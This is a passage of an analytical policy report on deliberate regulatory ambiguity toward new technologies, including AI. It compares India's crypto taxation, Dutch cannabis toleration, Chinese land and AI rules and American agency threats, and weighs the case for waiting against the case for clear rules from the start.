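# Deliberate regulatory ambiguity toward emerging AI capabilities

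## What a regulatory grey zone is and which cases are compared

India taxes profits from crypto-assets (digital tokens such as bitcoin) at 30 percent. Its finance minister and tax officials have said that paying the tax does not make the trade legal.

A regulatory grey zone exists when people openly carry on an activity that the law neither clearly permits nor effectively forbids. Grey zones are common around new technologies because products tend to reach the public before legislators have agreed what to do about them. Many close within a few years, when a parliament passes a law or a court rules. Others stay open because a government that could end them chooses to keep them, which is deliberate regulatory ambiguity. Officials reveal this intent in their statements or by shelving draft rules that were ready.

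Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. Some people argue that waiting preserves option value, which is what a government gains by putting off a hard-to-reverse decision until it knows more. Others want clear rules from the start, or a published promise of leniency with an end date.

### Four forms

India taxes cryptocurrency without recognising the trade as legal. The 2022 finance bill taxed income from any "virtual digital asset" at 30 percent, allowed no deduction except the cost of buying the asset and restricted the use of losses, according to JURIST's *India unveils tax reform bill introducing new cryptocurrency tax regime* (2022). The chairman of the tax board welcomed the new regime but warned that it "does not attach any legality" to the trade. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told the upper house of parliament that whether the profits were legitimate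 was a separate question, and that she would tax them because the state had a sovereign right to do so, as Firstpost's *Government has sovereign right to tax profit made from cryptocurrency transactions* recounts. The state collects money and information from traders but gives them no assurance against a later ban, even if they have paid all the tax they owe.

Unwritten toleration means that officials, as a policy, leave a known breach or an unlicensed activity unpunished without publishing any commitment to do so. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015), a study of Latin American cities, gives squatting, street vending and unlicensed taxis as examples. A councilor in a poor district of Lima told Holland about visiting squatters after a land invasion to show sympathy, because bringing in the police would suggest that the mayor does not fight for people's needs. The squatters' position depends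 entirely on officials keeping that attitude.

Written toleration is a published promise not to enforce, on stated conditions and often for a stated time. The best-known example is the Dutch policy on coffee shops. Selling cannabis in them remains a criminal offence, but prosecutors do not pursue it if the shop causes no nuisance, sells no hard drugs, sells nothing to minors, does not advertise drugs and keeps each sale to 5 grams. The Government of the Netherlands publishes these conditions in *Toleration policy regarding soft drugs and coffee shops*. TNI, a research and advocacy institute in Amsterdam, dates the formal policy to 1976, when it covered up to 30 grams. *The origins and future of the Dutch approach towards drugs* (Uitermark, 2004) defines *gedogen*, the Dutch word for the practice, as "organized toleration and targeted repression". Regulators elsewhere use similar tools, such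 as no-action letters (a regulator tells a firm that it will not act against a described product), safe harbours (protection for anyone who meets listed conditions) and sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). All of them rest on enforcement discretion, an authority's legal power to choose which breaches it pursues.

The fourth form is the "voluntary" rule backed by an unstated threat. Officials ask firms for something that no statute requires, and firms comply because of what the officials could do to them. India is again an example. *India's central bank backs crypto ban*, a Reuters story in GDN Online, reports that no rule stops Indian banks from dealing in crypto-assets, yet the big lenders keep away after repeated warnings from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which also supervises them. The Reserve Bank had tried a written order in 2018, but the Supreme Court struck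 it down in 2020, and a warning is much harder to challenge in court.

Real cases mix these forms. India combines a tax with warnings to banks. The Netherlands combines written and unwritten toleration. Under its written criteria, only residents of the Netherlands have been allowed into coffee shops since January 2013, but the Dutch government acknowledges on its website that active enforcement differs between municipalities.

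### Telling deliberate ambiguity from its lookalikes

Four other situations can look the same to a firm trying to work out where it stands.

A grey zone can result from vague drafting. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that are "machine-based" and have some autonomy. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that a firm might add a human layer on top of its software and argue that the result falls outside this definition. The paper calls this "avoision", meaning conduct that complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. Legislators may not have intended the gap that such firms exploit.

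Plain delay is also different, because the government intends to decide but has not yet done so, or is waiting for a report that really is coming. Deregulation, by contrast, is a decision. A legislature repeals a rule or writes an exemption, as the AI Act does for some open-source work and for systems built solely for scientific research. People can dispute the scope of such an exemption, but not its existence.

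The last lookalike is a state that cannot enforce its own law. Holland defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law" and distinguishes it from other outcomes by asking about capacity, then preference, then revocability. If the state lacks the staff or money to punish the breach, the result is weak enforcement. If it has the means and wants to use them, the result is ordinary enforcement. If it has the means but holds back, and has formally given up the right to punish, that amounts to legalization. Under forbearance, the state could punish, chooses not to, and could change its mind. The choice can be in writing. Holland counts President Obama's 2012 decision not to deport people brought to the United States as children as forbearance, because the next president could reverse it.

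Capacity is harder to judge than this suggests. Holland (2016) notes in *Forbearance* that a government can withdraw resources in order to avoid enforcement, so an inspectorate may lack staff by design. The book offers several methods for distinguishing politicians who are unable to enforce from those who are unwilling.

Holland's scheme deals with laws that exist but go unenforced. Many grey zones around new technology have no settled law to enforce, so the test of intent has to cover whether a government chose not to settle the rules, as well as whether it chose not to punish violations. The test depends mainly on whether the government could have decided, whether it explained why it did not, and who gains from the lack of a decision.

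The answer to the third question is the weakest evidence, since people can benefit from ambiguity that nobody planned. It still shows who would resist ending the ambiguity. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, Holland found that 60 percent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 percent for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Politicians in such a district have a reason to leave the law unchanged and unenforced.

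### Where the idea comes from: China's farmland

The phrase "deliberate institutional ambiguity" comes from Ho's 2001 article *Who Owns China's Land?*, which concluded that there is no unequivocal answer to who legally owns the land that Chinese farmers lease. A 1962 regulation gave ownership to the production team, the smallest unit of the commune. After the communes broke up in the early 1980s, the law gave ownership to the "farmers' collective" without settling whether the township, the administrative village or the smaller natural village, which had succeeded the team, represents it.

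The drafters knew the law left unclear who represented the collective's ownership. Some delegates said so when the national legislature revised the Land Administration Law in 1998, but the wording stayed essentially the same. A nationwide registration of collective land, begun in 1984, stopped just above the natural village, the level in dispute. According to Ho, the central leadership feared that consolidating anyone's title would set off an outburst of land disputes, and hoped that the competing claims would resolve themselves as the economy and the legal system developed.

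Ho argues that the Chinese state "sanctioned and perpetuated" the vagueness but did not create it. Whether a grey zone is deliberate therefore depends on why it continued rather than how it began. Vagueness that began as a drafting accident becomes policy once officials have noticed it, had the chance to fix it and left it alone.

The three questions have fairly clear answers for China, though the motive is less certain because Ho infers it mostly from the drafting record. The government had concrete proposals, including one from a party research office to give title to the villagers' committee and the villagers' group, and one from Zhejiang province to drop the lowest level. The arrangement kept things quiet for the central government, and Ho calls it the "lubricant" on which the land system ran. It also let local governments in the richer coastal regions take over villagers' land for construction.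 Ho thought the system credible for the time being but urged Beijing to clarify the boundaries of collective ownership, because the villagers stood to lose most.

Some recent writing on AI uses "ambiguity" in another sense. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how middle powers such as South Korea, Singapore and India may delay commitments to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. Their ambiguity is aimed at other governments. From here on, this report uses the word in Ho's sense, for ambiguity aimed at the people and firms subject to a government's own law.

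### A hard example: the bill that never arrives

A government that drafts a bill, does not introduce it, and gives a reason for waiting whenever asked may be deliberately ambiguous or may just have an ordinary backlog. India's crypto policy is close to this. In 2021 the government drafted a ban on private cryptocurrencies but never brought it to parliament, and it has repeatedly deferred a discussion paper on the subject, as GDN Online reports.

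The government could almost certainly have decided. It announced the 30 percent tax in the budget speech on 1 February 2022 and brought it into force on 1 April, so a lack of parliamentary time or drafting skill cannot have been the obstacle.

India's stated reasons for not passing a crypto law have changed. In February 2022 Sitharaman said that "banning or not banning will come subsequently", once consultations had given her input. Lokmat Times' *Taxing cryptos does not mean it has been legalized, says Sitharaman* also quotes these words, which on their own suggest that the government was simply delaying. In September 2025 Reuters obtained a government document in which officials wrote that regulating crypto-assets would grant them "legitimacy" and might make the sector "systemic", while a ban could not reach transfers between individuals or trades on decentralised exchanges. Dawn's *India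 rejects crypto legislation* (2025) reports these reasons, and Profit's *India resists full crypto framework, fears systemic risks* reports the conclusion that the government leaned towards passing no law and keeping partial oversight.

The case depends on the difference between those two reasons. A government waiting for consultations will have its answer when they end, but one that avoids a law because any law would confer legitimacy will still have that reason after any consultation.

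Officials have since gone back and forth between the two. In July 2026 the finance ministry told a parliamentary committee that a framework "would require significant international and domestic coordination", and described crypto-assets as unregulated except for tax, money-laundering and reporting purposes (ANI, *Parliament Panel*, 2026). By September the ministry opposed regulation and wanted to promote the Reserve Bank's own digital currency instead (Hindustan Times, *Centre opposes cryptocurrency regulation over investor risks*, 2026). In early October the committee had met eight times in a little over a year and was still weighing what to recommend (Hindustan Times, *House panel might consider recommending measures for cryptocurrency monitoring*, 2026).

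Several parties benefit. The treasury collects revenue, and the Reserve Bank keeps the tokens away from the banks. Nearly 39 million traders, by the tax department's estimate, can go on trading, though without the protection a licensing regime might give them.

India's ambiguity over crypto assets may reflect disagreement between agencies rather than a deliberate choice. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Warns Parliament Panel on Crypto as Economic Threat* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank favours a policy "leaning towards prohibition" and told the committee that India should not legalize the assets at this stage. The finance ministry, however, had at one point backed limited regulatory clarity. A stalemate between the two would leave much the same written record as a decision to do nothing, so for 2021 to 2025 the two explanations are about equally plausible. Stalemate is much harder to defend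 as an explanation from September 2025, because by then officials had written down why they preferred to have no law.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer adjusts by training on data. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

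Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. The developer can monitor it for misuse, change it or shut it off, and a government that wants any of this done knows which company to contact. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation, so informal pressure has little effect unless it comes before release.

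An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by itself, using tools, accounts or other software. It may run on a closed or open-weight model. It is legally distinct because it acts, by sending messages, spending money or changing files. Several bodies of law may therefore apply to one task, and it may be unclear whether the developer, the person who set the goal or the owner of the account is responsible for it.

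### Four disputed effects

The debate over grey zones is mostly about their consequences, and four of them recur. The first is investment. Unclear law may deter investors, or it may let firms build things that an early statute would have blocked. The second is offshoring. Users, firms and staff, and capital and listings can each move abroad without the others, so they need to be considered separately. For example, an Indian trader who opens an account on a foreign exchange moves money abroad but no jobs.

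Safety disclosure is what a firm tells regulators or the public about its product's hazards, tests and incidents. A firm in a grey zone may withhold information for fear that it will be used against the firm, or may volunteer it to keep regulators' goodwill. The remaining dispute is over how toleration affects later law. Legislators may learn from a period of toleration what to write into law, or toleration may build up an industry and a public that will oppose any law.

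### The cases

Five cases carry most of the comparison.

| Case | Country | Years | Form of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto-assets | India | 2020 on | Tax without recognition; informal warnings to banks |
| Cannabis sold in coffee shops | Netherlands | 1976 on | Written toleration of retail sale |
| Cannabis sold under state licence | United States | 2012 on | Written toleration by federal prosecutors, 2013–2018; largely unwritten afterwards |
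| Driver-assistance software | United States | 2015 on | Unwritten toleration: no federal approval before sale, with the power to order recalls in reserve |
| Ownership of rural land | China | Early 1980s on | Ownership left undefined; unwritten toleration of local practice |

The cases were chosen for variety of form and length of record. Each activity took place openly, and each government's statutes, guidance or official statements show what it was and was not willing to settle. The table includes cannabis and farmland, which are not new technologies, because they show toleration lasting for decades, long enough for its later effects to appear. No AI product has a record that long yet, so the table leaves out frontier models, open-weight models and agents, which the comparison is meant to help readers understand.

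This comparison has serious limits. It over-represents well-known failures because an exchange that collapses in an unregulated market produces court cases and news stories, while a grey zone that closed quietly after two years leaves almost nothing to study. It also makes governments whose papers do not leak look less deliberate than they are. The best evidence of India's intent, for example, is a document that reached Reuters.

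The cases also differ in much besides legal clarity. If Indian traders have moved to foreign exchanges, unsettled law is one possible cause, but another is a 30 percent tax with almost no deductions and little relief for losses, which would push people abroad even if the law were clear. Cannabis in the United States is subject to conflicting state and federal laws, which is not the case in the Netherlands. Disputes can also cause ambiguity. Governments tend to leave contested questions unsettled, as Ho thinks the Chinese leadership did with land, so trouble in a grey zone may come mostly from the existing dispute rather than the lack of clear law.

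There is rarely a control group. No country otherwise like India passed a similar crypto bill in 2021, so we can't compare India with one that did. Japan and Singapore chose to regulate and China to prohibit, but their banking systems and capital controls differ from India's. Comparisons within one country come closer. Dutch municipalities, for instance, decide for themselves whether to admit coffee shops, though towns that refuse them probably already differed from their neighbours. Holland's experiment in Bogotá avoids that problem by varying what voters hear about a candidate and holding the rest constant. But it measures only what people think of a politician who will not enforce the law, a much smaller question than what ten years of non-enforcement does to an industry.

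## The argument for leaving the law unsettled

People who defend a grey zone mostly argue that a government learns what a technology does by watching people use it, so it should watch first and write rules later. This argument depends on five claims: early rules rest on poor knowledge, rules are hard to undo, a grey zone produces better knowledge, the state can still step in afterwards, and firms that know the state can step in act carefully in the meantime. The first two claims alone are a reason to distrust early statutes, but not to prefer a grey zone to a ban or a supervised trial.

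### Early rules rest on poor knowledge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car thought the gravest problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, so a law based on its findings would have regulated dust.

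Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, makes a related case about American regulators. Wu, a law professor, argues that informal threats can work better than formal rules "when the industry is undergoing rapid change", because the facts are then "highly unclear and evolving". He finds informality much harder to justify in settled industries. A threat, in his sense, is a warning letter, an official speech or a private meeting in which an agency tells firms that it may act against particular conduct. The Reserve Bank of India's warnings to banks about crypto-assets are similar. Wu does not want agencies to stay silent, because he thinks an agency that ignores a young industry gives up the public's influence while the industry's practices are still forming.

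Wu's model case is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including each user's right to reach the applications of their choice, though no rule required them to. The following year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Within a month the company settled, paying $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Wu prefers this approach to rulemaking, which he thinks produces law "likely to last a long time based on poorly developed facts".

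Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, quotes much of the essay to attack it. He points out that an agency short of facts can gather them by holding workshops, opening an inquiry, or starting a rulemaking and dropping it if it proves unnecessary. The FCC did open an inquiry, but not until three years after Powell's speech. Brito also argues that a regulator who knows too little to write a sound rule can't issue a sound threat either.

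The point about inquiries is weaker than it looks because an inquiry can only collect facts that already exist. No workshop held in the 1900s could have measured the exhaust of millions of cars. The point about threats is harder to answer. A defender of leaving the law unsettled has to argue that a mistaken threat does less damage than a mistaken rule because officials can withdraw the threat.

### Rules are hard to undo

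Repealing a statute takes a new majority, and firms that have paid to comply with it will often defend it against competitors who have not. Tran lists technological lock-in and incompatibility with other countries' rules among the drawbacks of committing early on AI, and describes them as potentially irreversible. Indian officials had a similar fear when they wrote that regulating crypto-assets would grant them legitimacy, which is awkward to withdraw once millions of people have entered the market.

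Wu says that an agency can usually retract an informal threat that proves unnecessary. Brito notes that Wu cites no evidence for this, and expects the opposite because regulators want to protect their reputations. His example is the warning letters sent by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medicines. Courts tend not to treat such a letter as a final decision, so a company can rarely challenge one, and in some cases the agency has told government purchasers not to deal with the recipient until the matter is resolved.

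Brito's longest example is a company that two friends in Brooklyn started in 2009 with $2,000 to sell sets of small, powerful magnetic balls as desk toys. Children swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company, it changed its labels and put five warnings on each set, but by Brito's account the commission's threats still drove it out of business. He presents this as a single anecdote. It shows that nominally temporary pressure can permanently damage a firm, but not that a formal rule would have been gentler, since the injuries were real and a ban on the magnets would also have finished the company.

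The history of Powell's four freedoms gives the defender a partial answer. The FCC turned them into a policy statement and tried to enforce it against Comcast, a large cable company. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the order and the statement because the agency lacked the authority. One judgment ended the informal rule, and Congress had nothing to repeal. But by then the rule had shaped the industry's conduct for six years, and the FCC formally adopted similar rules later that year.

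### A grey zone produces knowledge

The best evidence for learning comes from China. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, sorts the central leadership's directives to the bureaucracy into three colours. Grey directives leave open what officials may do, or invite them to experiment. Black directives clearly endorse an action, and red directives clearly forbid one.

Rural industry shows how a grey directive can lead to a black one. In 1979 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a grey directive on enterprises run by communes and their subdivisions. It neither approved nor banned new ones, and told local governments to find solutions that suited local conditions within socialist principles. Some cautiously set up enterprises. Their success surprised the leadership, including Deng Xiaoping, and in 1984 a black directive endorsed collective enterprises as part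 of the economy. The number of these enterprises then jumped nationwide.

Ang also measured how common each colour is, using 184 keywords and a clustering algorithm to classify 4,923 central directives issued between 1978 and 2017. About 23 percent were grey, 20 percent black and 14 percent red, and the rest were routine administration. Beijing was therefore clear more often than vague. Grey directives were most common where officials knew least. Among directives on new industries, such as e-commerce and artificial intelligence, 59 percent were grey and only 9 percent red. In public security and in banking, more than a quarter were red.

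These figures describe the wording of orders, so they cannot show that officials learned anything. Ang also argues that constant vagueness would produce confusion, and that experiments are useful only within firm limits and when someone at the centre picks out what worked. With rural industry, many localities tried different things, and the centre could see the results before it decided. A grey zone that is uniform across a country allows no such comparison.

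The claim fails if nobody collects the data. India taxes crypto profits, but a tax return shows a trader's gains, not whether the exchange still holds its customers' tokens. China's oversight of generative AI has a similar gap. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "strategic lenient approach" behind rules that look strict. The 2023 measures require a security assessment before a company launches a public service that could shape opinion. Two weeks after they took effect, 11 firms had approval, and by the end of the year many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. By early 2024 no authority had used the new AI laws to hold a Chinese firm liable for an infringement.

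Such leniency would fit the argument if officials were studying the results, but Zhang gives reasons to doubt that they were, at least at first. The measures exempt AI that companies use internally or sell to other businesses. By January 2024 Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and about 40 had regulatory approval. The assessments dealt mainly with whether a model's output threatened the party's control of information, and much less with other hazards. Universities and companies largely ran their own ethics reviews, which made the results hard to track.

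Chinese regulators have since written rules that seem to draw on experience. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes a shift by July 2026 from broad principles to detailed, risk-based requirements covering AI ethics, autonomous agents and AI that imitates people. The final rules on AI companions dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale and banned virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports no official draft of a comprehensive AI law. Beijing has been writing rules for specific uses before a general law, as a government learning from experience would. A government reacting to one complaint after another would do the same, and we cannot tell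 which happened from the rules alone.

### What waiting is worth

The case for tolerating a new technology depends heavily on how much the government learns in the meantime. Suppose, hypothetically, that a technology is equally likely to be benign or harmful. The government can license it now, ban it now, or tolerate it for a year and then decide knowing which it is. If the technology is benign, toleration causes a small loss because firms invest later than they would with a licence. If it is harmful, the government stops it after a year of damage.

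| Choice | If benign | If harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| License now | +100 | −150 | −25 |
| Ban now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerate for a year, then decide | +90 | −30 | +30 |
| Tolerate for a year, but the harm cannot be recalled | +90 | −150 | −30 |

At even odds, waiting has the highest average value, +30. The best immediate choice is a ban, worth 0, so the option value of delay is 30. If *p* is the chance that the technology is harmful, licensing is worth 100 − 250*p* and waiting is worth 90 − 120*p*, so waiting is the best choice whenever *p* is between about 8 and 75 percent. Below that range immediate licensing is best, and above it a ban is.

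If the government learns nothing during the year, the gain disappears. Licensing the technology anyway yields +90 or −150, an average of −30. Banning it at that point averages −5, which is still worse than an immediate ban. This assumes that a year of benign use is worth 20, a fifth of the full benefit, just as a year of harm brings a fifth of the full loss.

In the last row of the table, the government discovers the harm but cannot stop it, and waiting is the worst choice, at −30. Intermediate cases matter more in practice, since officials rarely know in advance whether they could recall a product. If *q* is the chance that a harmful technology proves impossible to recall, waiting is worth 30 − 60*q*, so it beats a ban as long as *q* is below one half. That threshold falls quickly as the stakes rise. If the irreversible harm is 1,500 instead of 150, waiting is worth 30 − 735*q*, and a ban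 is better once *q* exceeds about 4 percent.

The same argument can therefore favour waiting on a payment app and oppose waiting on something that people can copy without limit. It also doesn't depend on the state staying silent, since a published one-year trial would produce the same +90 and −30. Defending a grey zone in particular requires showing that silence helps the state intervene later or makes firms more careful.

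### The state keeps the power to step in

A licence gives a firm rights, and even a published promise not to enforce the law may give it an argument in court. A firm operating where the law is unsettled has neither, so the government can change course without breaking a promise.

China left its consumer technology companies largely alone for years and then, between 2020 and 2022, opened cases and imposed penalties faster than American and European regulators could, as Zhang describes. It still does this on a smaller scale. By early May 2026 the country's internet regulator had begun a four-month campaign against AI abuses, its second in two years, and had extended it to agents and the poisoning of training data, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). Qing and Chan (2026), in *Governing by Ambiguity*, study Chinese policy on online platforms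 and treat its ambiguity as a way for the state to exercise power rather than a sign that it has stepped back.

But legal power is of little use against an industry that has grown too large to stop. For about two decades, almost all Chinese technology firms have raised foreign money through a structure called a variable interest entity. Foreign investors buy shares in an offshore holding company, which receives by contract the profits of a Chinese business that the investors are not allowed to own directly. The structure arguably defeats the purpose of China's limits on foreign investment in the internet sector, but the government has neither allowed nor prohibited it. In 2015 the commerce ministry drafted a foreign investment law with stricter controls. The law passed in 2019 without those controls, which many investors took as a sign that Beijing would tolerate the structure. Zhang, who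 tells this history, does not attribute the omission to the industry's size, but by 2019 a prohibition would have affected nearly every major Chinese internet company, which was not true when the practice began.

China's 2020–2022 crackdown is the obvious reply, since it hit some of the country's largest firms, but it also frightened investors and deterred new companies from entering the market. Chinese authorities also face less resistance from courts and legislatures than Western regulators do, so their record is poor evidence that an American agency could do the same.

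Regulators may lack the will to act as well as the power. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and Zhang concludes that it has little commitment to strict regulation. She still expects it to act decisively once a danger is clear, because failing to do so would damage its legitimacy. But she worries that the dangers of AI may become clear to senior officials only when it is too late to reverse them, the case in the table's last row.

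### Firms that fear intervention behave with care

Central bankers have made the best argument for silence itself. In May 1990 E. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told a Senate committee that the authorities should maintain "constructive ambiguity" about what they would do for a troubled bank, and how and when. He admitted that markets dislike uncertainty, "but that is just the point" (testimony reproduced in Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan*). A bank that is sure of a rescue can gamble, because it keeps the winnings and the public covers the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Uncertainty about a rescue gives a bank a reason to hold more of its own money against losses.

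Economists have built models in which uncertainty about bailouts makes banks more cautious. In *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, a government cannot credibly promise never to rescue a bank, because letting one fail costs too much, but always rescuing banks encourages recklessness. The lender therefore rescues with some probability, and the bank responds by holding more capital and liquid assets than the law requires, unless these are too expensive. Nosal and Ordonez (2016), in *Uncertainty as commitment*, model a government that waits to find out how far a crisis will spread. The worst-performing banks bear the cost of the delay, so each bank tries not to be riskier than its peers.

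The history of American banking is less encouraging. In May 1984, six years before Corrigan's testimony, Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank, collapsed. The federal deposit insurer guaranteed all its uninsured deposits and general creditors (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*). After that, any bank of similar size could make a fair guess at how the authorities would treat it. Congress later moved some way from discretion towards rules with a 1991 law that limited the Federal Reserve's lending to keep failing banks alive (Minneapolis Fed, *Restoring the Fed as Lender of Last Resort*). Even so, Lacker (2024), in *From the “Lender of Last Resort” to “Too Big to Fail”*, finds that the Federal Reserve's interventions in credit markets grew greatly in scale and scope over about 50 years.

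Ambiguity can also have unintended effects. Enoch (1997), in *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations*, warns that it may lead officials to be too lenient with weak banks, and Vinogradov (2010) argues that it can make banks invest too little when times are risky. Enoch would keep some ambiguity beforehand but insists on disclosure afterwards, so that others can check whether the support given to banks was proper. That seems a reasonable remedy, and technology regulators could adopt it by declining to say in advance what they would punish, then publishing what they did and why.

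The comparison with banks is limited because a bank is unsure whether the state will help it, while a technology firm in a grey zone is unsure whether the state will punish it. Fear of punishment makes a firm careful only if care lowers its chance of being punished. The delay model works because the worst performers are punished. If the government would respond to a scandal by banning the whole industry, a careful firm would spend money on safety and still lose its business. It might do better to grow as fast as possible, so that a ban becomes too disruptive to impose.

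Brito himself says the rest of the industry understood the message once Madison River had paid. But Powell had told firms in his speech which conduct he objected to, and left unclear only what would happen to those who ignored him. A firm that doesn't know which conduct officials dislike can only guess where to direct its effort.

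## The argument for clear rules from the start

People who want clear rules early often start from fairness. They argue that a government wrongs people when it punishes them for missing a standard it never stated, even if the standard was sensible. They also argue on practical grounds that unstated standards let officials play favourites and lead firms to take too much or too little care.

### Rules that people can follow

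Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the fairness argument its best-known form in *The Morality of Law* (1964). In it, a king named Rex tries to make law and fails in eight ways. At first he decides each case without rules. When he does write rules, he keeps them secret, backdates them, words them obscurely, lets them contradict each other, demands the impossible, and changes them so often that nobody can keep up. Finally, his judgments bear no relation to his published rules. Fuller thought that total failure in any one of these ways produces something that does not deserve to be called law.

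India's crypto policy does badly on this test. Traders have no rule on whether trading is lawful, and the fullest statement of the government's reasons became public only because Reuters obtained a document. The Dutch coffee shops do better because a shopkeeper can read the conditions and keep to them, even though the sales break the criminal law.

Fuller warned that false clarity can do more damage than honest vagueness. He thought lawmakers could often borrow everyday standards such as good faith, because traders already know roughly what they mean. This works less well for a new technology, which has no settled practice to draw on.

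Most legal systems let people do whatever the law does not forbid, so a trader whom the state simply leaves alone has little to complain about. Silence becomes unfair when officials can still penalize the trader later. Brito makes this point by quoting the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wanted government bound by rules "fixed and announced beforehand" so that people could foresee how it would use its power and plan accordingly.

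### Favourites, critics and small firms

Officials who enforce an unstated standard have to choose whom to pursue, and outsiders have no text to check their choices against. In the classic American example, a San Francisco ordinance in the 1880s required official consent for any laundry in a wooden building but gave no criteria for granting it. Supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of roughly 80 others. The Supreme Court ruled for the Chinese laundrymen in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) because the numbers made the discrimination plain.

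Favouritism is much harder to prove in an industry with five large firms. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. Regulators also had ordinary financial concerns about Ant's lending business, so the speech may not have been the deciding factor. A clear rule would have made any punishment for the speech easier to recognise, though it would not have stopped a government determined to punish a critic.

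Wu accepts that agencies abuse threats, and he lists uses he considers presumptively abusive, including threats meant to get around limits set by Congress. Brito replies that nobody would enforce the list, and that Wu's own model case would count as abusive under it, since the courts found that the FCC had no authority to impose Powell's four internet freedoms.

The same case shows why a firm's size matters. Madison River settled within a month, while the much larger Comcast went to court over the same principles and won. Madison River's settlement was expressly not a finding on whether the company had broken the law. The FCC's authority therefore went without a ruling from 2005 until Comcast won in 2010.

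Officials also communicate what they want through channels that take time to follow. American agencies increasingly govern new technology with informal tools, including workshops, voluntary best practices and even comments on blogs and social media (Huddleston, 2023). A large company can pay staff to attend the workshops, but a start-up with six employees probably can't. Firms that disagree with reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often have to give in or file slow, expensive appeals, according to a 2026 report for the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees American health policy. Small AI laboratories made similar complaints that year about the government's unpublished review of frontier models.

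But large firms don't seem to like ambiguity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules in return. They argue that a firm that has already chosen its best level of compliance gains very little by adjusting it when the law becomes less certain, but loses directly from the higher chance that a regulator will disapprove. So ambiguity may cost large firms money and still help them against smaller rivals, who are even less able to bear the uncertainty.

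Clear rules can also burden small firms. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device for which the FDA had eased its requirements with types for which it had not. Easing the rules led to more and better new technologies, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, without an increase in severe adverse events. Because these were established kinds of device and the FDA formally decided to relax the rules for each, the results are evidence against expensive rules more than against clear ones.

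### How a temporary threat became permanent

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, law professor Nathan Cortez (2014) replies directly to Wu. He accepts that a new product may fit badly into an agency's existing rules, but he rejects the conclusion that the agency should therefore rely on threats. He objects that threats become entrenched, because firms adapt to guidance issued as a stopgap and officials then have no urgent reason to replace it. The weak default lasts until a tragedy or other large failure revives interest in regulation.

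Cortez's main example is the FDA's treatment of medical software. In the 1980s, several patients died after the first software-controlled radiation machines gave them overdoses. The agency responded in 1987 with a draft policy on computer products, as Cortez recounts in a companion article, *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (2014). It relied on that draft for 18 years without finalising it or writing comprehensive software regulations, then withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it. The law firm Fish & Richardson wrote in *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* that this left industry "somewhat in the dark". The FDA wrote in its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) that it withdrew the draft because software products had multiplied and become more complex, and the draft no longer covered the issues.

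It is less clear that the draft policy made patients less safe. Software caused 6 percent of device recalls in 1983–1997 and 11.3 percent in 1999–2005, according to a researcher's presentation cited by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. But the share of recalled devices that used software also rose, from 24 to 49 percent, so in both periods software caused about a quarter of the recalls among devices that used it. The rise in software-related recalls therefore mostly reflects the spread of software, though a stricter policy might have reduced that fraction.

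Cortez would still allow threats as a short prelude to binding rules. His example is the FCC, which began with Powell's speech and adopted formal rules in 2010. An agency worried about acting too early can also experiment with what he calls timing rules, which control when a regulation takes effect or lapses, or with other enforcement methods. Both options limit how long the agency can leave the matter open.

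Later events weakened the FCC example, however. A federal court struck down most of the 2010 rules in January 2014. The agency adopted stronger ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck those down in January 2025. Internet providers had formal, published rules for much of that time but could not rely on them, much like the subjects of Rex, who changed the law too often. Binding rules provide certainty only if the agency has clear authority to make them and its later leaders keep them in place.

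### Too much care or too little

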